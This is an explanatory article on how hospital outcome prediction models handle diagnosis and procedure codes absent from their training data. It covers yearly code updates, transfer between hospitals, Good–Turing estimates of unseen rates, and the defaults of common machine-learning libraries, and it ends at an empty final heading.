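# Unseen Diagnosis and Procedure Codes in Clinical Outcome Models, and the Flags Used to Manage Them

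## Diagnosis and procedure codes as inputs to hospital prediction models

A hospital outcome model estimates the chance that a patient will die, return within 30 days or suffer a particular complication. Its inputs usually include age, vital signs and laboratory results, and often standard codes for the patient's diagnoses and procedures. Developers fit the model to past admissions. The fitted model can represent only the codes in its vocabulary, which are usually the ones that occurred in those admissions, but the hospital goes on recording others. An unseen code is a valid code in a patient's record that never occurred in the model's training data. An unseen-code flag, attached to the code or to the whole record, indicates that the model was not trained on that code.

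### From an admission to a risk

*A Multi-View Joint Learning Framework for Embedding Clinical Codes and Text* (Kong, King and colleagues, 2023) represents each admission as a set of codes, a set of clinical notes and an outcome such as death or readmission. One patient may have four codes and another thirty, so the developer has to convert the set into an input of fixed size. The simplest way is to give every code in the vocabulary its own column, which holds 1 if the patient has the code and 0 otherwise.

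In an invented example, a logistic regression model estimates the risk of death in hospital for a 78-year-old with a hip fracture and kidney disease caused by diabetes. The model starts from −4.0 and adds weights learned in training: 0.5 for age, 0.5 for raised creatinine (a blood marker of poor kidney function), 0.4 for the hip-fracture code and 0.6 for the diabetes code. It then converts the total, s = −2.0, to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s), which gives 0.12, a 12% risk of death.

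Neural networks replace the single weight with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the code, and combine the embeddings of all the patient's codes before computing a risk. *Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes* (Hama, 2025) reviewed 84 studies of such networks. Medications were the most common extra input, used in 38 studies, and the outcomes ranged from the diagnosis at the next visit to heart failure and death. Unseen codes are most likely to appear in data from later years or other sites, but only 7 studies tested how well the model carried over to these or to other patient groups.

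### The code sets

The most important American code sets for these models are ICD-10-CM, ICD-10-PCS and CPT. ICD-10-CM covers diagnoses in every care setting. ICD-10-PCS covers procedures on hospital inpatients, and only hospitals and similar facilities report it. Physicians use CPT to report their own services, including those to inpatients. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, describes these uses in its fact sheet *Health Care Code Sets* (2025). The same operation can therefore appear as an ICD-10-PCS code on the hospital's claim and a CPT code on the surgeon's, and a model trained on one of these sets has no input column for the other.

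ICD-10-CM codes run from general to specific as characters accumulate. Training slides from CMS work through the case of a patient who enters a rehabilitation facility after breaking the left hip:

- S72 is a fracture of the femur.
- S72.00 is a fracture of an unspecified part of the neck of the femur.
- S72.002 places it in the left leg.
- S72.002D adds that this is a later encounter for a closed fracture that is healing routinely.

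Only a complete code may go on a claim. Under the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), issued by CMS and the National Center for Health Statistics, a code without its full number of characters is invalid. S72.00, a loosely specified fracture, has three options for the side (right, left, unspecified) and sixteen for the final character, which makes 48 complete codes. In a model with a column per code, S72.002D has no more connection to its right-sided equivalent, S72.001D, than to pneumonia, unless the developer supplies the hierarchy separately.

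Every ICD-10-PCS code has seven characters, and each position specifies a fixed aspect of the procedure. CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-PCS Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting 2026* give the example 0JHT3VZ, which means medical and surgical (0), subcutaneous tissue (J), insertion (H), trunk (T), through the skin (3), infusion pump (V), no qualifier (Z). Changing the trunk to the leg gives 0JHW3VZ, which is not a valid code because the table for this operation allows infusion pumps only in the trunk. CPT codes, which the American Medical Association (AMA) owns, have five characters. According to the AMA's *CPT® code set overview*, the main codes run from 00100 to 99499, ordered broadly by type of service and anatomy, and a separate group of temporary codes covers new technology.

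For the year beginning October 2026, ICD-10-CM has 74,879 codes, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*, and ICD-10-PCS has 79,258, according to CMS's *ERRATA* for that year's release. Hama reports more than 15,000 distinct ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV, a public research database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, so most of the official codes are absent even from a data set that researchers consider large.

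### Distribution shift and the code with no data

Write x for everything the model takes in about an admission and y for the outcome. The training data follow a joint distribution P_train(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of inputs and outcome. The patients on whom the hospital later uses the model follow P_use(x, y). Distribution shift means that the two differ:

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

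*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of dataset shift. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes, for instance because the hospital starts to admit older patients. In prior probability shift, the frequency of the outcome, P(y), changes. In concept shift, the risk for the same inputs, P(y | x), changes, as when a new treatment reduces deaths among patients with an existing diagnosis.

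Developers can often correct for a change in the mix of inputs. If 5% of the training patients were over 85 but 15% of current patients are, the model has still learned from some patients of that age, and the developer can weight each training patient by P_use(x)/P_train(x), which makes the over-85s count three times as much. For an unseen code, P_train(x) is zero, so there are no training patients to reweight and no observed death rate to learn from. In a logistic regression without regularization, a coefficient of −10 for the code fits the training data exactly as well as +10, because the code's input is zero for every training patient. The model's handling of the code therefore depends on its design or on an assumption that relates the code to familiar ones.

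A code can be absent from the training sample for two reasons. It may have been created after the data were collected, or it may describe a disease so rare that no patient in the sample had it. In both cases, the model has no data on the code, but the patient's age, laboratory values and most other codes will usually be represented in the training sample.

### Rare codes, missing values and wrong codes

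A rare code occurs in the training data, but too seldom for the model to learn its effect well. If three training patients had the code and one died, the observed death rate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 91%. This is weak evidence, but more data would narrow the interval. Kong and colleagues also distinguish rare codes from unseen ones. They expect a model with an independent embedding for each code to do poorly on rare codes, and to produce arbitrary output on unseen ones even when the training data contain similar codes.

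A missing value is a gap in the record, such as a potassium level that nobody measured. The model has a column for it, and the training data normally include other patients with the same gap. A missing diagnosis code leaves no visible gap. If nobody coded a patient's diabetes, the column holds 0, just as it would for a patient without diabetes. An unseen code is in the record, but the model has no column for it. Unseen codes are also distinct from "unspecified" codes such as J18.9 (pneumonia with an unspecified organism), which are ordinary valid codes for cases where the record supports nothing more precise.

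Wrong codes are harder to distinguish from unseen ones. A coder who enters S72.001D for a broken left hip has used a valid code for the wrong leg, and checks for unfamiliar codes aren't designed to catch that. A coder who drops the last character of the correct code, S72.002D, enters S72.002, which is invalid and also absent from the model's vocabulary. Software that checks only the vocabulary will report this typing error as an unseen code, so it also needs to check the official code list for the right year. CMS's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Annual Update to the Medicare Code Editor (MCE)* (2026) applies the new codes to patients discharged on or after October 1, regardless of admission date.

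### AUROC and calibration

Researchers mostly judge outcome models by the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. Suppose two patients died, with predicted risks of 30% and 10%, and three survived, with predicted risks of 20%, 5% and 2%. Of the six possible pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the model ranks five correctly and misranks only the pair with risks of 10% and 20%. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

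The AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving all five risks leaves it at 0.83. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 10% risk, about ten should have the outcome. If twenty do, the model underestimates risk in that group.

The distinction matters for unseen codes because they may affect few patients at a time. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 500 die. Twenty patients have an unseen code for a dangerous condition, and the model gives each of them a 10% risk of death. It therefore predicts two deaths among them, but eight die. Those eight deaths among 500 will hardly change the overall AUROC, even though the model underestimated the risk for these twenty patients by a factor of four.

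### When a code becomes available

Coders assign codes from what clinicians have documented, and they finalize the codes for a hospital stay after the patient has left. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock, has a cardiac arrest some days later and dies. Early in the stay, only the abdominal pain was available to a model, but a researcher who downloads the finished record gets all the codes. A model that "predicts" death from them has label leakage, meaning that its inputs include information that would not exist at the time of the prediction and that partly reveals the outcome.

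Ramadan and colleagues trained models to predict death in hospital from ICD codes alone, to find out how strong the effect could be. They used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients in MIMIC-IV, and 2.0% of the admissions ended in death. They trained on the earliest 70% of admissions, tuned on the next 10% and tested on the last 20%, excluding from the later sets any patient who also appeared in training. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, a random forest 0.971 and XGBoost, another method built on decision trees, 0.973. These AUROCs were higher than those of published models that used many more kinds of input from the same database.

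The models' most influential codes explain the result. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by 220, brain death by 113 and an encounter for palliative care by 98. A do-not-resuscitate order was the most important input to XGBoost. The largest multiplier in the logistic regression, 390 for subdural hemorrhage with deep coma, was imprecise, with a confidence interval from 29 to 5,284, probably because very few patients had that code. XGBoost also made heavy use of a code for superficial injury to the cornea. The researchers speculate that clinicians document a scratched eye when the patient is otherwise stable.

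Models that predict outcomes within the same admission often use ICD codes as inputs. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, prioritizing the most cited from each year. Of the 92 that predicted something within the same admission, 37 (40%) used ICD codes as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against it. The review covers only these two databases, and Ramadan and colleagues did not test a model restricted to codes known early in the stay, so it is unclear how much the codes improved performance in each of the 37 studies. The finding is still a reason to distrust a very high AUROC from any same-admission model that uses diagnosis codes.

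Keeping only the diagnoses that hospitals mark as present on admission can still give a model information that was unavailable at admission. Coders add the mark after they have assigned the codes, and it describes when the condition began, regardless of when it was diagnosed. Under the CMS and NCHS guidelines, if a patient is admitted with pneumonia and the physician identifies the bacterium a few days later, the code that includes the bacterium still counts as present on admission.

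The remaining option is to use only what was in the system at the time of the prediction. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends freezing the information visible when the prediction is requested. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), which predicts deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours, drops MIMIC-IV's diagnosis codes altogether because they carry no time stamp. Ramadan and colleagues allow diagnoses from a time-stamped problem list, as well as codes from earlier admissions if nobody has since edited them in a dispute with an insurer.

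An unseen-code flag can also help only with codes that are present when the model makes its prediction. If coders will not assign a code until next week, flagging it cannot improve a prediction the ward needs today. A retrospective test that computes flags from discharge codes may therefore show a benefit that no bedside model could obtain. A readmission model that runs once coding is complete can use flags on all of a stay's codes. A model that relies on earlier admissions can also use flags, but with a delay, because a diagnosis code that took effect in October reaches the model only when a patient who received that code comes back.

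## How codes come to be missing from training, and how often

### Large code sets and small samples

Most official codes never occur in any one hospital's data, even in a database as large as MIMIC-IV. For procedures, this is partly because ICD-10-PCS has a separate code for every permitted combination of operation, body part, approach and device. Its medical and surgical section alone has 68,493 codes, according to CMS, and no hospital performs most of those procedures in the few years that a training set covers.

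Coders also leave many diagnosis codes unused. *Standard Vocabularies to Improve Machine Learning Model Transferability* (Kiser, Eilbeck and colleagues, 2022) lists 87 ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes for urinary tract infection, one of the most common complications of surgery. Among surgical patients at two health systems in Utah, 11 of these codes appeared at both systems, 15 at only one, and 61 at neither. A larger sample would include some of those 61, but each additional year of data adds fewer new codes than the last, because the codes still missing are the rarest.

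### Yearly updates

Other codes are missing because they did not exist when the training data were collected. New ICD-10-CM and ICD-10-PCS codes take effect each October, when the federal fiscal year starts, so the "2027" codes have applied since October 2026. ICD-10-PCS also had a smaller update in April 2026. CPT codes change each January.

The October 2025 counts below come from *What Is in the AHA’s Coding Clinic Fourth Quarter 2025 Release*, a summary by the American Hospital Association's coding office. The April 2026 counts come from *ICD-10-PCS Code Updates* by HIA, a medical coding company. For October 2026, the diagnosis counts come from *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*, a news item by the documentation specialists' association ACDIS, and the procedure counts come from CMS. The AMA announced the CPT counts for 2026 and 2027.

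| Code set and effective date | New | Revised | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10-CM, October 2025 | 487 | 38 | 28 |
| ICD-10-CM, October 2026 | 190 | 4 | 30 |
| ICD-10-PCS, October 2025 | 156 | 0 | 27 |
| ICD-10-PCS, April 2026 | 80 | 0 | 2 |
| ICD-10-PCS, October 2026 | 103 | 3 | 38 |
| CPT, January 2026 | 288 | 46 | 84 |
| CPT, January 2027 | 299 | 74 | 80 |

A model trained on hospital discharges up to September 2025 and still in use can now receive up to 677 diagnosis codes and 339 inpatient procedure codes that did not exist then. Each figure is less than 1% of its code set.

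The number of new codes is a poor guide to the number of patients affected. Of the 190 diagnosis codes added in October 2026, ACDIS counts 33 for pregnancies that continue after the loss of a twin and 17 for poisoning by cycloparaffins, a group of hydrocarbons. A model that predicts deaths among adult inpatients will seldom receive any of these 50 codes as input. Dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease in which the heart enlarges and weakens, had a single code, I42.0, until September 2026. HIA lists the three codes that replaced it: I42.00 (unspecified), I42.01 (familial or genetic) and I42.09 (other). Since I42.0 is no longer a complete code, every new patient diagnosed with the disease now has a code that is absent from an older model's training data, even if that data included thousands of patients with the disease.

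CPT has had larger replacements of this kind. For 2026, the AMA deleted the existing codes for restoring blood flow to the legs and introduced 46 new ones. For 2027, new maternity codes replace a decades-old bundle that covered a whole pregnancy. But more than half of the new CPT codes for 2026 were for proprietary laboratory tests or emerging services, many of which may never appear in a hospital outcome model's data.

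A deleted code keeps its column in the model, but the column holds 0 for every new patient. A revised code also keeps its column, though the new wording may change which patients receive the code. Changes to the ICD-10-CM index can also move patients from one existing code to another. HIA gives the example of a polyp in the cecum, the first part of the large intestine. The index used to direct coders to a code for a benign tumor, but since October 2026 it has directed them to one for a polyp of the colon. If both codes are in the model's vocabulary, the patient's input changes but an unseen-code flag stays off.

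Billing systems switch to the new codes on a fixed date. Under CMS's *October 2026 (2027 File) Update of the International Classification of Diseases* (2026), the contractors that process Medicare claims download a complete replacement file of diagnosis codes each year, then update and test any local checks that use those codes. A prediction model, however, keeps its old code vocabulary until its developer changes it.

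### New diseases and the switch to ICD-10

The American code for COVID-19, U07.1, took effect on April 1, 2020. Until then, coders combined a general coronavirus code, B97.29, with a code for the patient's illness, such as viral pneumonia. The first COVID-19 patients therefore had pre-pandemic codes, and a check for unseen codes could easily have missed them. From April, the same check would have flagged every patient with the new code.

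Developers have less data to work from for a new disease than for a split code. After the split of the dilated cardiomyopathy code, a hospital still has years of outcomes recorded under I42.0, and a developer can use them to estimate the risk for the three new codes. In early 2020, no hospital had past outcomes for COVID-19. Records of other viral pneumonias were the nearest substitute, and nobody knew how closely COVID-19 resembled those diseases.

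The largest change came on October 1, 2015, when American hospitals replaced ICD-9 with ICD-10. The code for uncomplicated type 2 diabetes, for example, changed from 250.00 to E11.9. A model trained only on ICD-9 codes would have had no usable diagnosis codes for patients discharged from that day on, although the patients and their diseases were much the same as the day before. Hospitals also began coding inpatient procedures in ICD-10-PCS that day, while physicians kept using CPT.

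Training data that span the switch avoid this complete break, but they split patients with the same disease between two codes. Kiser and colleagues' data run from July 2014 to August 2017 and contain both kinds of code. A disease with 30 patients in such a data set might have 12 under the old code and 18 under the new one. A model with a column per code then has fewer patients to learn from for each code.

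### Three unseen rates

The unseen rate has three versions, which can differ widely for the same hospital:

- By distinct code, it is the number of different unseen codes divided by the number of different codes in use.
- By occurrence, it is the number of times coders entered an unseen code divided by the number of times they entered any code.
- By patient, it is the share of patients with at least one unseen code.

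Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients with ten codes each. These 10,000 occurrences include 2,000 distinct codes, of which 100 are unseen and occur once each. The unseen rate is 5% by distinct code (100/2,000) and 1% by occurrence (100/10,000). The share of patients with an unseen code is 10% if the unseen codes all belong to different patients, but 1% if ten patients have ten each.

When codes are missing because the training sample was small, the rate by distinct code is usually the highest of the three, because the missing codes are rare. A code update can reverse this. If I42.00, I42.01 and I42.09 were the only unseen codes among the 2,000 in use, the rate by distinct code would be 0.15%, but the rate by patient would be 1% if 1% of patients had dilated cardiomyopathy. The rate by patient is the most informative for a hospital deciding whether the problem deserves attention, since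 each affected patient has a prediction that may be wrong.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Developers can estimate the rate by occurrence from the training data alone. The formula goes back to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Let N be the number of code occurrences in the training data and n1 the number of codes that occur exactly once. Then

P(next occurrence is a new code) ≈ n1/N

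To see why, take one occurrence at random out of the training data and check whether its code still appears in the rest. The code will have disappeared only if it occurred exactly once, and n1 of the N occurrences are of that kind. The algebra is short. If each occurrence is an independent draw in which code i has probability p_i, the expected number of codes seen exactly once is

E[n1] = Σ N p_i (1 − p_i)^(N−1)

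Dividing by N gives Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(N−1), which is the probability that one draw produces a code absent from the other N − 1 draws.

Take a hospital with 400,000 code occurrences, in which 2,000 codes occur once. The estimate is 2,000/400,000, or 0.5%. With ten codes per admission, and if codes were independent of one another, the share of admissions with at least one unseen code would be

1 − (1 − 0.005)^10 ≈ 0.049

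or about 4.9%. So a rate that looks negligible by occurrence would affect roughly one admission in twenty.

However, codes are not independent. A patient with one unusual code is more likely to have another, so the unseen codes fall on fewer people. With an average of 0.05 unseen codes per admission, at most 5% of admissions can have one, which happens if no admission has more than one. The share falls to 0.5% if unseen codes always come ten at a time.

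The same reasoning applied to whole patients does not require codes to be independent. The developer counts the training patients who have at least one code that no other patient has, and divides by the number of patients. This also handles repeat admissions better. If one patient with a very rare disease is admitted five times, the disease's code occurs five times and adds nothing to n1, even though the code would have been unseen if that patient had gone elsewhere.

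Both versions of the formula assume that future patients and coding practices resemble those in the training data. Their estimates are too low when the code set changes, because a code that does not exist yet cannot occur in the training data and so adds nothing to n1. Suppose 1% of the admissions in the example have dilated cardiomyopathy. I42.0 then occurs about 400 times in the training data, and the estimate is 0.5% whether or not the code is about to be replaced. Once the three replacement codes take effect, the true rate by occurrence rises to about 0.6%, and the share of admissions with an unseen code rises by up to 1 percentage point. In September 2015, the formula could have given 0.5% for an ICD-9 data set, just before nearly every diagnosis code changed.

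For a scheduled update, the developer can add a correction by counting how often the deleted codes occurred in the past year, since patients with those conditions will need other codes. The correction still misses new codes for patients who would previously have been given a broader code that remains valid. The codes added in October 2026 for sinusitis caused by dental disease are probably an example.

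### Moving a model to another hospital

The Good–Turing estimate is also unreliable when a hospital adopts a model trained elsewhere, because the two sites may code similar patients differently. Kiser and colleagues' study allows a direct count of the codes missing from training. They used 5,775 operations at University of Utah Health to train models to detect infections after surgery, then tested the models on 15,434 operations at Intermountain Healthcare. The inputs were diagnosis codes, drug names and laboratory tests.

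| Inputs | In training | At Intermountain | Shared | In training only | Unseen at Intermountain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes | 7,708 | 6,859 | 4,392 | 3,316 | 2,467 |
| Drug names | 1,311 | 531 | 531 | 780 | 0 |
| Laboratory tests | 540 | 536 | 352 | 188 | 184 |
| Total | 9,559 | 7,926 | 5,275 | 4,284 | 2,651 |

Of Intermountain's 7,926 inputs, 2,651 (33%) were unseen, meaning they were absent from training. Kiser and colleagues emphasize that 4,284 of the 9,559 training inputs (45%) were absent at Intermountain. The model had learned from those inputs, but their columns were empty there. The two figures can differ widely. Among drug names, 59% of those in training were absent at Intermountain, but none of Intermountain's were unseen.

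About 36% of the distinct diagnosis codes at Intermountain did not appear in the Utah training data. The training sample was small, so many of these may be rare codes that no Utah patient happened to have. But sample size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Intermountain had more than twice as many operations and still used fewer distinct diagnosis codes. The counts do not give the share of code occurrences or patients affected, and both could be far lower than 36%. When Kiser and colleagues merged the inputs into broader groups, only 12 laboratory groups and no diagnosis or drug groups were unseen at Intermountain, and the models lost less accuracy when moved there.

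Moving a model between countries can produce a much larger mismatch. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, applied CLMBR-T-Base to UK Biobank, a research cohort of about half a million British volunteers. CLMBR-T-Base is a health-record foundation model, a large model pretrained on patients' sequences of medical events and reused for many prediction tasks. Its developers used 2.57 million patient records from Stanford. The UK Biobank data contained 50,702 distinct codes for conditions, procedures, drugs and vaccines. Hegselmann and colleagues looked for exact matches in the model's vocabulary, then used published tables that link equivalent codes and broader concepts. After about two weeks' work, they had mapped 7,969 codes, or 16%.

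The mapped codes accounted for 25% of the medical events, so the model received no information from the other 75%. The gap between the two rates is modest, so many of the unmapped codes were in common use. Mismatches on this scale also occur outside UK Biobank. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026) reports an overall out-of-vocabulary rate of 69.8% for a model transferred from a children's hospital to MIMIC.

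Some of the 42,733 unmapped UK Biobank codes may have occurred in the Stanford data, but too rarely to enter the vocabulary of CLMBR-T-Base. Such codes would not be unseen in the strict sense. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that the model's developers kept only the most frequent codes. It gives the vocabulary size as 65,536 entries, while Hegselmann and colleagues count 26,249 codes. The difference probably arises because the model has several entries for one laboratory test, each for a different range of results.

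## What a model does with a code it has never seen

The effect of an unseen code depends largely on how the software converts codes into numbers. Some methods leave the code out, some replace it with an average or random value, and some stop with an error.

### One column per code

An unseen code has no column in the model's input, and most software leaves it out. The patient's input is then identical to that of someone without the condition who has the same age, laboratory results and familiar codes.

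Many developers create the columns with scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. Its *DictVectorizer* accepts a set of codes for each patient and ignores, without warning, any that did not occur in the data used to set it up. Its *OneHotEncoder* handles fields with one value per patient, such as the main diagnosis. An unfamiliar value causes an error by default, but the "ignore" setting puts 0 in all of the field's columns instead.

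The "ignore" setting makes a model treat an unseen diagnosis as a known one if the developer has omitted the known diagnosis's column. Developers often omit one column in regression, because zeros in all the others already identify that diagnosis. A patient with an unseen main diagnosis also has zeros in every column, so if the omitted diagnosis is appendicitis, the model predicts that patient's risk as if they had appendicitis.

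The developer can also set a minimum frequency, say 20 patients, and have the encoder put all rarer codes into one shared column. Unseen codes can then go into the same column and receive the weight the model learned for rare codes as a group. The textbook section *Approaches for Novel Categories* suggests such an "other" category when new values may appear. The group's weight is a reasonable guess for a code that is absent from the training data because the disease is rare, but a poor one for a code that has just replaced a common code.

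### A worked example

A hospital uses logistic regression to predict readmission within 30 days, and runs the model once coding is complete. For one patient, age, laboratory results and familiar codes add up to −3.0. This total is the log-odds, and the formula from the first section converts it to a risk:

1/(1 + e^3.0) = 0.047, or 4.7%

The patient also has a new code, for a condition that adds 2.0 to the log-odds. The correct total is −1.0, which corresponds to a risk of 26.9%. But the model has no column for the code, so the code adds nothing and the prediction is 4.7%. Among 100 such patients, the model predicts about 5 readmissions and about 27 occur. If nurses phone every patient with a predicted risk above 10%, they call none of these patients.

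The effect of the same missing 2.0 depends on the patient's total. At a total of −6.0, the model gives a risk of 0.2% when the true risk is 1.8%. At 0, it gives 50% when the true risk is 88.1%. The model can also overestimate risk. If a new code lowers the true log-odds from −3.0 to −4.0, the true risk is 1.8%, but the model still gives 4.7%.

Now suppose the condition had an old code, and the model learned its weight of 2.0 from thousands of patients. On October 1, two new codes replace it. A patient discharged on September 30 receives the old code and a predicted risk of 26.9%. An otherwise identical patient discharged the next day receives one of the new codes and a predicted risk of 4.7%, because the model applies the weight of 2.0 only to the old code.

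The two new codes may separate a milder form of the disease from a more severe one, with true weights of 1.5 and 2.5. The old code's weight of 2 would have been off by 0.5 for each form. The model has no learned weight for the new codes, so its errors are 1.5 and 2.5. An unseen-code flag could reduce these errors if training had given it a suitable weight.

### Average-outcome encoding

A field such as the main diagnosis can have thousands of possible values. Developers can replace each code with the average outcome of the training patients who had it, which avoids creating thousands of columns. If 30 of 200 patients with a code died, the code becomes 0.15. Encoders usually pull this number toward the overall average when a code has few patients.

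No patients in the training data have an unseen code, so a target encoder assigns it the average outcome across all training patients. scikit-learn's *TargetEncoder* does this and has no setting for raising an error instead. *Target Encoder* from scikit-learn-contrib, a companion collection of tools, does the same by default but lets the developer choose to raise an error or return a missing value.

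If 3% of all training patients died, an unseen main diagnosis is encoded as 0.03. The model treats it as a diagnosis of average risk, which is too low for a disease that kills 27% of patients and too high for one that kills almost none.

CatBoost, a library that builds prediction models from decision trees, uses a similar calculation. CatBoost's *Transforming categorical features to numerical features* gives the formula, here in terms of deaths:

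value = (deaths among patients with the code + prior) / (patients with the code + 1)

Under the usual settings, CatBoost gives each value its own column only in fields with at most two values, according to its *Categorical features* page. A diagnosis field has more, so CatBoost converts each code to a number using a formula. The formula combines a prior, which is a constant from the model's settings, with two counts: the training patients with that code and those among them who died. For an unseen code, both counts are zero and the value equals the prior, which may not match the hospital's death rate. In CatBoost's own example, the prior is 0.05.

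CatBoost's training data includes patients who get the prior, the same value it gives an unseen code. The software shuffles the training patients and calculates each patient's value from earlier patients with the same code, so the first patient with each code gets the prior. A data set with 2,000 codes has 2,000 of these first patients in each shuffle, however common each code is. The model can therefore learn roughly what to expect when a code has no history, although these patients all have codes that already existed when the training data were collected.

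CatBoost can also calculate how common each code is, relative to the most common one. An unseen code gets a value slightly below those of the rarest training codes, so the model will tend to treat it like them. This works better when the unseen code is for a rare disease than when it replaces a common code.

A change of format can have the same effect as a change of code set. CatBoost matches values as text, and its *FAQ* warns of incorrect predictions when the training data contain "1.0" and the new data contain "1". Diagnosis codes carry a similar risk because some databases store I42.0 as I420. If a hospital's new data feed drops the dots, a model that matches codes as text will treat almost every diagnosis code as unseen.

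### Decision trees

A decision tree sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no questions and bases each prediction on the outcomes of the group the patient ends up in. Libraries such as XGBoost and LightGBM add up the results of many trees. If the input has one column per code, the questions have the form "does the patient have code A?" An unseen code never produces a "yes", so the patient follows the same branches as a patient without the condition.

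These libraries can also work with the diagnosis field directly. The tree then splits patients by whether their diagnosis is in a listed group, for example heart attack, sepsis or stroke. Suppose 20% of the training patients in that group died, against 3% of the others. A new stroke code isn't on the list, so a patient with that code gets a predicted risk of 3%. But the software could have made the same split by listing the low-risk diagnoses instead. The new code wouldn't be on that list either, and the patient would get 20%. Both versions give identical predictions for every familiar code, so the training data offer no reason to prefer one.

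According to XGBoost's *Categorical Data*, XGBoost follows this rule for category numbers outside the range in its training data. Since version 3.1, its Python interface can also store category names and convert new data to match. It cannot convert a name that was absent from training, because that name has no valid number. The documentation does not specify whether the prediction then goes ahead, so a developer has to test it. The documentation recommends retraining the model as the best solution, but also suggests training with an "unknown" category or mapping the new code to a similar old one.

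LightGBM treats unseen categories as missing values, according to its *Advanced Topics* page. Tree libraries differ in how they handle missing values. Scikit-learn's *sklearn.ensemble.HistGradientBoostingClassifier* learns at each split which branch suits the training patients whose value is missing. H2O, another machine-learning library, also learns which branch to use, and according to its *Missing Values* page, the method assumes that values are missing for a reason.

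Treating an unseen code as a missing value can produce misleading predictions. In some hospitals, the main diagnosis may be missing mostly for patients who went home within hours, a group with a low risk of death. A model that has learned this pattern will also assign a low risk to a patient whose coder entered a clear diagnosis from a new code set.

Faulty numbering causes a different error, in which the model treats one familiar code as another. Suppose the training data contain three codes, a, b and c, which the statistical language R numbers 1, 2 and 3. If a new batch contains only a and c, R numbers them 1 and 2, and XGBoost treats every c as b. If the hospital scores patients one at a time, R numbers each patient's code 1, and XGBoost treats it as a. XGBoost's R package does not correct this automatically, so the developer has to supply the original list of codes with every batch. Checking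 the original codes for unseen ones would not catch the error, because all of them are in the vocabulary.

### Embedding tables

A neural network looks up each code's embedding in a table with one row per code in the vocabulary. If a code has no row, the software may drop it. *PORTER* (Guo, Vettese and colleagues, 2026) applied a health-record foundation model from a children's hospital in Toronto to MIMIC, and the software dropped every event whose code had no row. The table had separate rows for different ranges of a test's results, so the software could drop an event even if the test itself appeared in the training data.

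Other networks keep a spare row in the embedding table for unknown codes. The row carries useful information only if it was updated during training, for instance because the developer assigned rare codes to it. Otherwise it keeps its initial values. All unseen codes share this row, so a new code for a mild rash has the same embedding as a new code for heart failure.

A developer can give every official code a row in the embedding table by loading the whole code list, but the model still learns nothing about a code that no training patient has. Embeddings usually start as random numbers, as they do in the network that Kong and colleagues built, and training adjusts them to reduce the model's errors. An unseen code's row keeps its random values unless the training method also shrinks unused rows toward zero, in which case the code has little effect, much as if it had been dropped.

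A random row can change a prediction substantially. A simple network might multiply each of the 64 numbers in an embedding by a learned weight and add the results to the log-odds. If the random numbers have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the squares of the 64 weights add up to 25, the unseen code shifts the log-odds by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √25 = 0.5. For a patient whose other inputs give log-odds of −3.0, the total will usually lie between −4.0 and −2.0, a predicted risk of about 2% to 12%. The shift is the same for every patient with the code, but retraining the network from a different random start would change it.

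Guo and colleagues deliberately gave each event description a fixed random vector and trained the rest of the network around it. On the Toronto hospital's own records, the mean AUROC over 74 prediction tasks was 0.879, almost as high as the 0.884 they achieved with vectors from a text model. The network had learned what each random vector stood for. They then renamed nearly every event in the same records, so each renamed event got a new random vector, and the mean AUROC fell to 0.780. They had refitted the final prediction step on the renamed records before measuring this, so a model left unchanged would probably have done worse.

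### Software that stops

Stopping with an error prevents a wrong prediction, but it can also block correct predictions for other patients. If a hospital scores 200 patients in one batch with scikit-learn's default setting, one unseen main diagnosis stops the calculation for all 200. *Novel Levels in Held-Out Set(s)*, a course text on R, shows a milder failure, in which the unseen value becomes missing and only that patient gets no prediction.

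Software engineers have good reason to avoid crashes in a live service. Network Perspective's *Handle unseen categorical values safely at inference*, a code-review checklist, counts a crash as a failure and scikit-learn's "ignore" setting as a pass. In a hospital model, switching from a crash to "ignore" replaces a visible failure with a risk estimate that looks plausible but may be wrong. The checklist also counts it as a failure when software silently turns a new value into a real category without a deliberate policy. The "ignore" setting does this if the developer has omitted a column, as in the appendicitis example.

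The table gives the documented defaults. Except where it mentions an error, the documentation describes no warning to the user.

| Software and input | Default for an unseen code | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, one field converted to columns | Stops with an error | Zeros in all columns, or the shared column for rare codes, with or without a warning |
| scikit-learn, a set of codes converted to columns | Ignores the code | Check the codes before conversion |
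| scikit-learn, average-outcome encoding | Overall average outcome | Check the codes before conversion |
| LightGBM, diagnosis field used directly | Treats the code as missing | Check the codes before conversion |
| XGBoost, category numbers | Treats the code as outside the named group at each split | Retrain, add an "unknown" category, or map to an old code |
| XGBoost, category names in Python | Not specified | Same as for category numbers |
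| CatBoost, diagnosis field used directly | Uses the prior, since both counts are zero | Check the codes before conversion |

### Why nobody notices

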